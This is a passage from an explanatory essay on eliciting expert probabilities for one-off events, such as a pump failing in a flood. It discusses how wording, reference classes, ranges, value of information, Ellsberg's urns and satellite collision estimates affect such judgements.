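| Raptors v. Hornets | 73% | 63% | 19 points | 15 points |
| Grizzlies v. Clippers | 61% | 60% | 14 points | 9 points |

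For the last game, the average answer hardly changed, probably because the fans disagreed about which team was better, but individual answers still moved towards 50%.

### Two ways of looking at one event

Two modes of thinking that Kahneman and Tversky distinguished in 1982, as Fox and Ulkumen report, could explain this. In the "singular" mode, a person considers the tendencies of one particular case, and in the "distributional" mode, she sees it as one of a class of similar cases. An engineer might think about this pump's bearings and the height of its control panel in the singular mode, and remember how many such pumps failed in earlier floods in the distributional mode. Both kinds of evidence belong in her event probability, but a question may bring only one of them to mind.

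Fox and Ulkumen connect the singular mode with seeing an event as knowable, and the distributional mode with seeing it as a matter of chance. They use "epistemic" and "aleatory" to describe how the uncertainty appears to a person, which may have little to do with how much of the variance would remain if she learned theta.

Even small children seem to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment in which children aged four to six had to catch a block that would come through an orange or a green door, depending on the block's colour. Before the experimenter drew the block from a bag, most children put a tray under each door. After he had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one. Like the people guessing at a covered coin, they had learned nothing new about the outcome, but they now behaved as if they should know it.

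Ülkümen and colleagues report in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (2016) that adults also tend to say "I'm 80% sure" about something knowable and "there's an 80% chance" about something random. In earlier work that Fox and Ülkümen describe, people who had to complete "I am __% sure that" relied more on the strength of their impressions, while people who had to complete "I think there is a __% chance that" relied more on frequencies. An analyst who asks one engineer how sure she is and another what the chance is may therefore get answers that are based on different evidence.

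### Why some events attract extreme answers

People are much more willing to claim complete certainty about facts than about future events. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that participants in a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates gave a probability of 0 or 1 in 25% of answers to trivia questions, but only 1.3% of answers about basketball games.

Giving more extreme probabilities when a question seems more knowable needn't be a mistake. Someone who has seen a map can be certain that France is larger than Spain, but nobody can be certain who will win a basketball game. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 205 people recruited online for probabilities on twelve subjects, from the sizes of oceans to football, and for ratings of how knowable or random each question seemed. The more knowable a subject seemed on average, the further its answers were from 50%, with a correlation of 0.91.

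In their study of college basketball, 150 fans judged the same 28 games but differed in how knowable they thought the results were. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of knowability went with answers about 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. Among the quarter of ratings that put the games as most knowable, 16% of the answers were 0 or 100%, while none were in the lowest quarter. These differences are harder to justify as good judgement, because everyone judged the same games and the fans who found them more knowable were no better at picking winners.

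To explain this, Tannenbaum and colleagues separate how strong the evidence seems from how far a person lets it move her probability. If she rates one team's strength at A and the other's at B, they write her odds on the first team as

odds = (A/B)^k

where k measures her sensitivity to the evidence. Suppose she thinks one team is 1.5 times as strong as the other. If k is 1, her odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If k is 2, they are 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Across the twelve subjects, the model's estimate of k was more than four times as high for the most knowable subject as for the least.

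A high k is sometimes correct. In another experiment, 199 people compared the temperatures of pairs of American cities, either averaged over the previous year or on one day picked at random. Their k was 2.17 for the yearly average and 1.53 for the random day. The difference makes sense, because a generally warmer city will nearly always have the higher yearly average but will often be colder on a given day.

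The last experiment tried to change k without changing the question. A hundred students predicted a long series of Xs and Os. Half had instructions to look for a pattern, and the other half believed the order was random. All of them then judged which of two cities would be hotter on a coming July day. The pattern-seekers' answers were 2.9 points further from 50%, but the standard error was 1.6 points, and the two groups rated the weather questions almost equally knowable. This is only weak evidence that an analyst could make an expert more or less cautious by changing her frame of mind.

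### When extreme answers help

A more extreme answer can be more or less accurate, depending on how often such events happen. Suppose a forecaster says 0.8 instead of 0.7, and her penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Her average penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.28 if such events happen 60% of the time, but falls from 0.13 to 0.10 if they happen 90% of the time.

In the three studies they could score, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that seeing events as knowable usually improved scores on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones, with no reliable difference overall. People who saw events as knowable were worse calibrated, meaning their probabilities were further from how often the events happened. But they had better resolution, meaning their probabilities differed more between events that happened and events that didn't. Someone who gives every baseball team a 50% chance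 of winning is well calibrated, but her forecasts are useless for choosing between teams.

Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that analysts could stress chance where forecasters tend to be overconfident, and stress what is knowable where they tend to be underconfident. They hadn't tested this as a method. Analysts would also need to know in advance which way their experts err, and they usually won't know this for a rare flood.

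### Fifty answers, and how many were right

The best-known evidence that people judge single cases and frequencies differently comes from *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991). The researchers gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zip was invented before or after 1920. They also drew 25 West German cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which city was larger in every possible pair. After each answer, the students said how confident they were in it, from 50% to 100%. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

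| Out of 50 questions | General knowledge | Randomly drawn cities |
|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 26 | 36 |
| Number right implied by average confidence | 33 | 35 |
| Students' own estimate of the number right | 25 | 27 |

Psychologists often summarise such results by saying that people are overconfident about single answers but underconfident about how many they got right (for example, Fox and Ulkumen, citing Griffin and Tversky (1992) among others). In Konstanz, the students made these two errors on different sets of questions. On general knowledge, they were overconfident about single answers but nearly right about how many they got right in total. On the cities, their confidence in single answers was right on average, but they underestimated their total by about nine.

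Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by saying that the students thought of a different reference class for each question. To judge whether Heidelberg is larger than Solingen, a student uses clues that usually work for German cities, such as whether a city has a well-known football team. These clues fail more often when someone has picked the questions to be tricky. To estimate how many of her answers were right, she thinks of past quizzes, which were usually tricky. To check whether the subject matter was responsible, the researchers picked out 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones and found the same overconfidence.

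In both sets, the students' two kinds of answer are inconsistent, with a gap of eight or nine questions. The expected number of correct answers is the sum of the probabilities that each is correct, even if the questions differ or are not independent. A student whose confidence averages 67% should therefore expect to get 33 or 34 out of 50 right, not 25.

The students' percentages didn't seem to be estimates of how often they would be right. At the end, they estimated how often they had been right at each level of confidence. For answers they had been 71–80% confident about, they estimated 64%, but the actual figure was 70%. In a second experiment, the researchers told 97 new students that X% of the answers they gave a probability of X% should be correct. These students were still about 15 points overconfident on general knowledge. An analyst who hears "I'm 75% sure" shouldn't assume that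 the expert would accept a bet at 3 to 1, and should check with a probability wheel or a few bets.

### Detailed stories and base rates

Wording also affects how often people commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For example, an engineer may think a certain pump is unlikely to fail, but think it more likely that driftwood will block the inlet and the pump will then fail. The second can't be more probable, because every failure that follows a blockage is also a pump failure. Fox and Ulkumen cite several studies in which fewer people made this mistake when they had to judge frequencies. If an engineer has to say how many of 400 pumps would fail, and how many would fail because of driftwood, she can see that the second group is part of the first.

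Frequencies also help people remember base rates, which are how often something happens across a whole class. According to Fox and Ulkumen, people use base rates more when a problem looks like one of a series, and when they are told to think like "a scientist analyzing data" rather than to understand an individual's personality. The expert may therefore forget the other pumps when asked about the event, and leave out what she knows about this pump when asked about the proportion.

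Gigerenzer (1991) went further in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, arguing that most of these so-called errors don't break the rules of probability and can vanish once researchers distinguish single cases from frequencies. Kahneman, Tversky and others disputed this. The LessWrong post *So you think you're a Bayesian* quotes Gilovich and Griffin, who write that frequency questions sometimes improve judgement, sometimes make it distinctly worse, and quite often leave it about the same. They cite studies for all three results.

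That seems the safer view for elicitation. Counting cases makes it easy to see that one group contains another, but it won't correct an engineer's wrong idea of how often pumps fail. The Konstanz students' estimates for the cities were also frequencies, and they were far too low.

### Estimating a proportion from patients

Another weakness of the quiz questions as evidence is that when somebody gives a poor answer about the population of Heidelberg, nobody can tell whether she had the wrong belief or expressed a sensible belief badly. *Design of the experiments*, the plan for a UK project on elicitation in health care, gives this as one reason for controlling what participants know.

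*Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 72 students, all with a health background or in clinical training, played doctors in a computer game. On each simulated day, a student chose one of two pills for between 6 and 13 patients and saw how many recovered. Afterwards the game asked each student for a probability distribution for the share of the whole patient population that would recover if everyone took the better pill. The researchers knew exactly what each student had seen, so they could calculate the distribution the student should have given.

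The students' distributions had the right means on average, but the wrong widths. In one version, students saw 25 days of results from a pill with a steady success rate, and their distributions were typically about four times too wide. In the other, they saw 10 days of results from a pill whose success rate varied from day to day, and their distributions were typically about half as wide as they should have been.

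Errors in the width of a distribution don't change the probability for one patient, but they strongly affect how far new evidence moves it. For a beta distribution, making the spread four times too wide divides a+b by about sixteen, so a student who had seen about 240 patients would revise her estimate as readily as if she had seen 15. In the erratic version, the students' distributions implied about four times as much evidence as the students had. They may have counted patients when they should have counted days. An engineer could make the same mistake by treating ten pumps that survived one mild flood as ten independent tests.

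Another experiment is relevant when an expert's cases differ from the client's. Students saw a mixture of two groups of patients, with between 60% and 80% from one group, and then estimated the recovery rate in a population split equally between the two. They were about as accurate as when they estimated the rate for the mixture they had seen. This adjustment was simple, though, because they had seen results for both groups.

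The game included no question about the next patient, so it shows how well people can judge a proportion from cases they have seen, but not whether they would give the same number for a single case.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, studied judgements that involve both variation in a population and imperfect knowledge of it. People's distributions had roughly the right spread for the population. But according to an earlier version of the paper, people didn't widen them to allow for their own uncertainty about where the population lay. They knew they were uncertain, but didn't know how to adjust their distributions for it.

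An expert asked directly for the probability of a one-off event may leave out much of the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an engineer thinks that floods at a pumping station have an average depth of one metre, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and that the pump fails if the water rises above two metres. If depths follow a normal curve, she gets a probability of failure of about 2%. But if her estimate of the average is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of half a metre, the probability is about 8%. An analyst can help by asking her separately how uncertain she is about the average, then combining that with the variation between floods.

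### What carries over to working experts

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, sports fans and people recruited online. None of the experiments asked practising engineers or doctors both questions about the same event. Experts' greater knowledge may not make them less sensitive to the wording. In two of their studies, Tannenbaum and colleagues found signs that seeing a question as knowable affected people's answers most when they felt well informed. They call this result tentative.

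Nearly all the tasks also had an obvious class, such as games between two teams or pairs of German cities, so they are most relevant to questions about a pump with hundreds of others like it. They offer little guidance on the rock slope at Åknes or the first pumping station of a new design, where an expert may have no class to think of, whatever the wording.

The Konstanz result is also less relevant to pumps than it looks, because the students estimated how often they themselves had been right, not how often something happens in the world. An engineer won't necessarily give a lower number for the share of pumps that fail than for the chance that this pump fails. The basketball example is a closer match because only the wording differed, but it involved 75 fans and three games. Thinking of several games, each with two possible winners, moved the fans' answers towards 50%, whereas thinking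 of the whole class of pumps might move an engineer's answer towards the usual failure rate, which could be 2%.

A better test would have practising engineers answer both questions about the same pumps, some weeks apart and in random order. *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* describes a similar design, in which the same people gave both direct probabilities and quantiles for a random sample of stocks. Until somebody does this with engineers, an analyst can't correct their answers by a standard amount, but can check whether each engineer's answers to the two questions are consistent.

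### Asking both ways

Where a suitable class of pumps exists, the analyst can ask an engineer for her quantiles for theta, the proportion that fail, and separately for the probability that this pump will fail. He should ask other questions in between and not show her the mean of her distribution for theta until she has answered both, or she may repeat it as her probability for the pump. If several engineers take part, half can start with the pump and half with the proportion. He should also use the same wording for the chance of failure each time.

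He then compares her event probability with the mean of the fitted distribution, not the median. Odds are a better guide than percentage points to whether a gap matters. The gap between 0.30 and 0.35 is small, but 0.01 is ten times 0.001, even though the two are less than one percentage point apart.

When the numbers differ, the analyst should show the expert both and ask why. Suppose her mean for the 400 pumps is 0.3 and she gives this pump a probability of 0.5. If she has seen a crack in its casing, both answers may be right, and the client with this one pump should use 0.5. If she assumed the mains would stay on when she judged the 400 pumps but not when she judged this one, the analyst needs to reword the questions and ask again. If she can't name any difference and would happily swap this pump for another, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

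With rare events, asking about the proportion may reveal something an expert left out when she judged the single event. The bridge expert whose median proportion was 0.01 might also give 0.01 as the probability that one such bridge will fail, although the mean of her distribution was 0.027. When the analyst points out the difference, the expert may decide that very high proportions are less likely than she said, or that 0.01 was too low for the single bridge.

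The analyst should keep a record of the engineer's original answers, because people may change their minds just to remove a disagreement. Bojke and colleagues report another experiment in which students saw a made-up group opinion. Of the 47 students whose answers differed from the group's, 27 changed them, compared with 5 of the 25 whose answers agreed with it. The students who changed their answers had been about as accurate at the start as those who didn't. So if the engineer's two numbers match after the discussion, the analyst should still ask what persuaded her.

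An analyst can check whether an expert's probabilities for many different pumps are consistent, even if the pumps aren't exchangeable. Suppose her separate probabilities for 20 pumps add up to 7, but when he asks how many of the 20 she expects to fail on average, she says 4. Like the Konstanz students, she has contradicted herself, and she needs to reconsider either the total or the individual probabilities. The analyst has to ask for the average rather than the most likely number of failures, because the two can differ. For example, suppose ten pumps share a control box that has a 0.3 probability of letting water in, and all ten fail if it does and none fail otherwise. The average number of failures is then 3, but the most likely number is 0.

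If nobody can explain the remaining gap between the two answers, the analyst can work out what the client should decide under each. The standby pump is worth hiring only if the probability is above 0.4, so answers of 0.35 and 0.45 lead to different decisions. Their average is 0.40, where hiring the pump and going without it cost the same. The client would do better to pay for an inspection.

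## Whether to report a range around a one-off probability

An engineer tells her client that his pump has a 0.3 probability of failing in this flood. He asks how sure she is of that, and she says, "Somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6." She could mean at least five different things:

- In a large population of such pumps, between 10% and 60% would fail.
- Other engineers he might have asked would give answers from 0.1 to 0.6.
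- She finds it hard to put a number on what she believes, and could have said anything in that range.
- If somebody opened the pump and looked at the seal, her probability would move to somewhere in that range.
- She thinks the evidence doesn't favour any one number between 0.1 and 0.6 over the others.

### Whether a personal probability can be uncertain

Some statisticians would object to the client's question. Dawid explains that if probability is a degree of belief, there is no such thing as an unknown probability, because a person who had to bet would have to name a number. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, compares a degree of belief to the reading on a mental thermometer that measures how certain a person is of a statement. He asks what it would mean to use a second thermometer on the first. Nor can the outcome show whether 0.3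 was right, because once the flood has or hasn't happened, its probability is 1 or 0.

This is a good objection to the idea, which the client may well have, that his pump has a true probability of failing and the engineer is fairly sure it lies between 0.1 and 0.6. But she can still be unsure what she would believe if she knew more. Suppose a colleague who shares all her opinions will open the pump tonight and check for the faulty seal. As in the seal example, the colleague will then put the probability of failure at 0.1 (with probability 0.6) or 0.6 (with probability 0.4). The engineer would adopt either answer if she heard it, so the colleague's number is an expert assignment for her.

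Dawid points out that her probability now must equal the average of what she expects the colleague to say, which is again 0.3. If the average were 0.4, she should already be saying 0.4. So merely knowing that the colleague exists gives her no reason to change her odds. Howard reasons the same way about his "definitive" number. The engineer can therefore say both "0.3" and "0.1 or 0.6 once we have seen the seal" without contradicting herself. But she has to mention the seal, because the range would be different if the colleague were going to inspect the wiring instead.

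### A 95% interval for one deal of a card

The psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke made a well-known attempt to put a range around a single case, starting with a card game. A dealer deals one card from a full deck, and the player wins unless it is a diamond, so his chance of winning is 75%. The psychologists calculated 95% confidence intervals for his success rate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. The intervals were 74–76% for 10,000 deals, 66–82% for 100 deals and 12–99% for a single deal.

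They used a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 for estimating a proportion from n observations. With p as the observed share of wins, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

Putting p = 0.75 and n = 1 into the formula gives (2.67 ± 2.10)/4.84, an interval from 0.12 to 0.99. But the success rate observed on one deal can't be 0.75. As Dawid says, it can only be 0% or 100%, and no confidence interval usefully describes that. The player also has nothing to estimate, because he knows what is in the deck.

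Hart and his colleagues used the card game to criticise scales that predict whether violent offenders will reoffend. In one category of such a scale, 35% of 116 offenders had reoffended. They gave an interval of 27–44% for the group, then set the sample size, n, to 1 in the same formula to get 3–91% for an individual in it. They concluded that for individuals the results were "virtually meaningless". Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, answer that the data still describe 116 people when n is set to 1. The formula also fails when only one person has been observed. It gives 0–79% if the person doesn't reoffend and 21–100% if he does, so when the true risk is 20%, the "95%" interval includes it only 80% of the time.

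In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) conceded some of their earlier critics' points. But they argued that if their margins of error for individuals were wrong, the real margins were unknown or impossible to calculate, which would be just as unacceptable for anyone who wanted to use the scales in court.

They were right that such data can't show how risk varies from person to person. Imrey and Dawid prove this with two imaginary populations. In one, everybody has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If you pick two people at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does and a 16% chance that neither does. You could tell the populations apart only by observing the same people several times.

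But a court that knows only which population a man comes from should give him a 60% risk in both cases. It may also want to know how far off a figure like 35% could be because only 116 people were studied, and the group interval of 27–44% shows this. Imrey and Dawid add that if somebody had a 50% risk of attempting murder in the next week, we would at least consider protecting the likely victim, even if the 50% was only an estimate. A margin of 3–91% would only make that decision less clear.

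### Proportions, disagreements and rough numbers

Advice from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) seems to be the opposite of Dawid's. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014) compares two experts who both give a median of 0.5 for a proportion. One has quartiles of 0.45 and 0.60, and the other 0.30 and 0.75. Dstl says a customer could reasonably base an important decision on the first expert's 0.5, but that it would be unwise to rely much on the second's.

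That is good advice for a customer who faces many similar events or can put off deciding until he knows more. It doesn't help a customer who must decide now about one event, because he needs only the mean of the distribution, however wide it is.

Dstl also applies the method to one person's choice. If military experts need to judge whether a warlord will do x or y, an analyst can ask how many times out of ten he would do x, and then ask for a distribution around the answer. Dstl admits that this may seem confusing, but says an expert with no idea might pick five or eight at random, and the distribution would show that she was guessing. The distribution can reveal a mistake, since an expert who says "eight" but draws a flat curve shouldn't be giving 0.8 when the curve's mean is 0.5. But the warlord will make this choice only once, so the curve doesn't describe how often anything happens. The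 analyst could expose the same mistake by offering the expert a few bets.

In that case, the expert has no settled number to report. An engineer might be unable to choose between a bet on the pump and a bet on a probability wheel set anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. Nau, in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, suggests recording such judgements as lower and upper probabilities, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) describes a more modest view, on which feeling unsure is useful only for deciding which probabilities to revise. When a person's probabilities contradict each other, she changes the ones she feels less sure about.

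The client can ignore this kind of roughness if it doesn't affect his decision. The standby pump is worth hiring only if the probability is above 0.4, so anything from 0.25 to 0.35 leads to the same choice. If the range were 0.35 to 0.45, the analyst should spend more time with the engineer. The width of the range is also a poor guide to how much the engineer knows. Most people have no trouble giving exactly 0.5 for heads on a coin hidden under somebody's hand, even though they don't know which side is up.

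The analyst should describe a range of answers from different experts as disagreement, not as a margin of error. In the example based on the CReDo workshop, ten experts gave probabilities from 0.09 to 0.49. The analyst should tell the client about this range, because it suggests that some of the experts know something the others don't. But a narrow range wouldn't have shown that the experts were right, since they might all have relied on the same mistaken report.

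### How far the number might move

In the film *Zero Dark Thirty*, about the hunt for Osama bin Laden, one CIA officer tells the agency's director that the chance bin Laden is in the compound is "a soft sixty". An analyst says 95%, and makes clear that she means 100%. The director doesn't ask what "soft" means. Rougier (2019), in *Confidence in risk assessments*, points out that it could mean that the officer isn't confident, or that he means 60% at most.

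Rougier thinks the director should have asked how much each person's probability might change with another week or two of intelligence, since he had perhaps three weeks in which to launch a mission. Suppose he wanted at least a 50% chance of success, and the mission would fail 20% of the time even if bin Laden was there. The probability that bin Laden was there would then need to be at least 0.5/0.8, or about 63%. A probability of 60% would be a reason to wait if it might soon rise to 80%, but a reason to call the mission off if nothing could change it. Rougier advises the director not to reveal his threshold before he hears the answers, in case it anchors them.

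The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability "resilient" if it would change little when the person holding it learned more. Rougier's prospective interval lets an expert report this resilience. A 90% five-year prospective interval is the range in which the expert is 90% sure her own probability will lie in five years.

He calculates such an interval for Icelandic volcanoes. Iceland had 12 large explosive eruptions in 289 years of good records. If they happen at random at a constant but unknown rate, the probability of at least one next year is 4.2%. In five years, his probability for the following year will be just under 4.2% if there has been no large eruption in the meantime, or 4.5% if there has been one, so his five-year interval is 4.2–4.5%. His 30-year interval is 3.8–5.0%. With only one year of records, the five-year interval would be roughly 10% to 80%.

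A client can check an interval like this, unlike "fairly confident", by asking the expert again in five years. Rougier admits that she might be tempted to shade her new answer to fit the old range. His calculation also assumes that nothing will make her abandon the model. To guard against that, he suggests that she imagine her probability has risen well above the upper limit and spend five or ten minutes writing a history of how it happened.

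The expert has to say what kind of information she has in mind. Pearl borrows an example from de Finetti about a football team whose star player may be suspended. In Pearl's version, the team's chance of winning is 0.4 if everything goes badly, and it rises by 0.1 for each of three events: the star plays, the pitch is dry, and the club confirms a bonus. A fan who gives those events probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 puts the team's chance of winning at 0.53. That probability will be between 0.4 and 0.7 once he knows about all three events, and 0 or 1 after the match ends.

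De Finetti warned that you can produce any range you like around the same probability by choosing the information cleverly. In Pearl's example, a hidden bell will ring if and only if a fair coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would change your probability from 0.5 to 1, but being told that the bell exists wouldn't make most people feel less sure of the 0.5. Pearl therefore counts only possible causes of the event, and possible causes of whatever the person has already observed.

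Pearl also thinks confidence shouldn't depend on what anyone can find out. He considers a patient with a 10% chance of stomach cancer who refuses to answer questions. The doctor can't learn more, but Pearl says she is no more confident in the 10% than she would be with a cooperative patient she hasn't yet questioned. That seems right as a description of how the doctor feels. But the refusal matters a great deal for deciding what to do, because it leaves her no reason to wait. An expert who reports a range to a client should base it on information the client could get before he has to decide.

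### What it is worth to look first

A spread around a probability can affect even a single decision if you can learn something before deciding. Suppose one coin is fair and another has the same face on both sides, and you think the second coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. A bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. With either coin, the bet is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average.

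Now suppose you may examine both sides of the coin before deciding whether to bet. Looking at the fair coin tells you nothing new, so the bet is still worth 0.1. With the other coin, half the time you will find two heads, bet and gain 0.6. The rest of the time you will find two tails and keep your money. The bet is now worth

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3

so you should be willing to pay up to 0.2 for a look at it.

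Howard shows that learning whether the event will happen is always worth at least as much as learning the definitive number. Foreseeing how the fair coin will land would also be worth 0.2, although examining the coin is worth nothing.

The same calculation works for the standby pump. At a probability of 0.3, the client doesn't hire it. If he could first learn theta, the share of such pumps that fail, he would hire the standby whenever theta was above 0.4 and save £100,000 × (theta − 0.4) on average. The table shows what learning theta first is worth under each of the four beliefs that give a probability of 0.3.

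| Belief about theta | Value of learning theta first | Value of learning whether this pump will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.3 | £0 | £18,000 |
| Beta(30,70) | About £30 | £18,000 |
| Beta(3,7) | About £2,200 | £18,000 |
| 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | £18,000 | £18,000 |

With Beta(3,7), theta has only a 23% chance of being above 0.4, and usually wouldn't be far above it, so a £5,000 survey of other pumps would waste money for this one decision. But if all the pumps have the same control box, and a £5,000 test would show whether it is watertight, the client should pay for the test. The engineer's range is useful to the client here because it shows whether new information could take her probability past 0.4.

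If a decision maker can't learn anything more in time, a range around the probability can't improve the decision. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* criticizes official guidance for this reason. The guidance, which covers risks ranging from terrorism to public health, urges analysts to show how uncertain they are about their probabilities. The paper argues that doing so often has no value of information.

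### Ellsberg's urns

People often care about the spread even when they can't learn anything before deciding. The best-known evidence comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist who described several urns in 1961. One contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You will draw one ball, and you have two choices to make:

- Would you rather win a prize if the ball is red, or if it is black?
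- Would you rather win it if the ball is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

Most people choose red in the first case, and black or yellow in the second. No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more probable than black. In the second case, yellow wins either way, so choosing black or yellow implies that black is more probable than red.

People seem to prefer the bets whose chances they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. Theories of imprecise probability allow for this by letting a person hold a set of probabilities for an event, which for black could be every value from 0 to 2/3. If she judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning, she prefers red (1/3) to black (0), and black or yellow (2/3) to red or yellow (1/3). *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983) develops a theory of this general kind, adds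 a measure of how reliable the probabilities are, and compares the theory with experiments on how people choose.

An engineer can express an imprecise probability through the prices at which she would buy or sell a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the pump fails. She would buy it for £10 or less and sell it for £60 or more, but won't commit to either at prices in between. Her lower probability is then 0.1 and her upper probability is 0.6.

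People who defend such ranges say giving a range is more honest than giving a single number when the evidence is thin. Preferring the known chances may also be sensible if you suspect that whoever filled the urn wants you to lose.

Critics reply that this caution can lead someone to turn down a sure profit. Someone whose probability for heads runs from 0.3 to 0.7 may refuse to pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, and then refuse to pay 0.4 for one that pays 1 on tails. Together the tickets cost 0.8 and are certain to pay 1, so she has given up 0.2. A defender can answer that she would have bought both if somebody had offered them together, but in real decisions people don't always know what the next offer will be.

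The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had another reply, which works for an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. If you can choose which colour to bet on, you can choose by tossing a fair coin. Your chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever the mix, just as it would be if you had counted the balls. The argument is strong for urns, but the client with the pump can't use it, because he loses money if the pump fails and can't toss a coin to change which outcome loses him money.

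Ellsberg's urns therefore show that many reasonable people dislike unknown chances, but they don't show whether a client should pay to avoid them. The client would also need a further rule to act on an imprecise probability of 0.1 to 0.6, because the range lies on both sides of his 0.4 threshold. Planning for the worst case means hiring the standby, and he might follow that rule for every pump he owns without noticing how much it costs him. Rougier's more practical objection is that when experts come from many fields, as in a national risk assessment, it would take too many resources to make sure they all mean the same thing by such a range.

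### When poor data make a risk look small

A more serious objection to relying on one number comes from satellite tracking. Operators track satellites and debris, estimate how close two objects will pass, and often calculate the probability that they will collide. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) points out that once the tracking data are bad enough, making them worse lowers this probability.

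Suppose that two objects will collide if their centres come within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate is that they will miss by 50 metres. If the error in each direction follows a normal curve, the standard calculation gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the error | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 10 metres | About 1 in 80,000 |
| 35 metres | 1.5% |
| 200 metres | 0.12% |
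| 1 kilometre | 1 in 20,000 |

With small errors, the operator can be nearly sure that the objects will miss. With very large errors, the objects could be almost anywhere within a few kilometres of each other, so a collision would be a coincidence. A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk, so the encounter counts as high risk with an error of 200 metres but not with an error of 1 kilometre. With a 1-kilometre error, the calculation can't give more than 0.005%, even if the objects are on course for a direct hit.

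Balch and his co-authors call this problem false confidence. They recommend that operators move a satellite whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap, which keeps the risk of collision below a level the operator chooses. But an operator with very poor data would have to move for many harmless encounters.

A Bayesian can defend the 1 in 20,000. If debris is equally likely to pass through any nearby spot, then about one in 20,000 such encounters will end in a collision. Balch and colleagues want a guarantee for the encounters in which a collision is coming, and an average over all encounters doesn't provide one. Whether the average or the guarantee matters more depends on what the operator is trying to achieve.

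Both sides could still agree that the operator should know how much the probability might change. Another radar pass that cut the error to a metre or two would nearly always bring the probability close to zero, but about once in 20,000 encounters it would bring it close to 1. If there is time for another pass, the operator can compare its cost with that chance of avoiding a collision. Otherwise, he has to decide using the data he already has.
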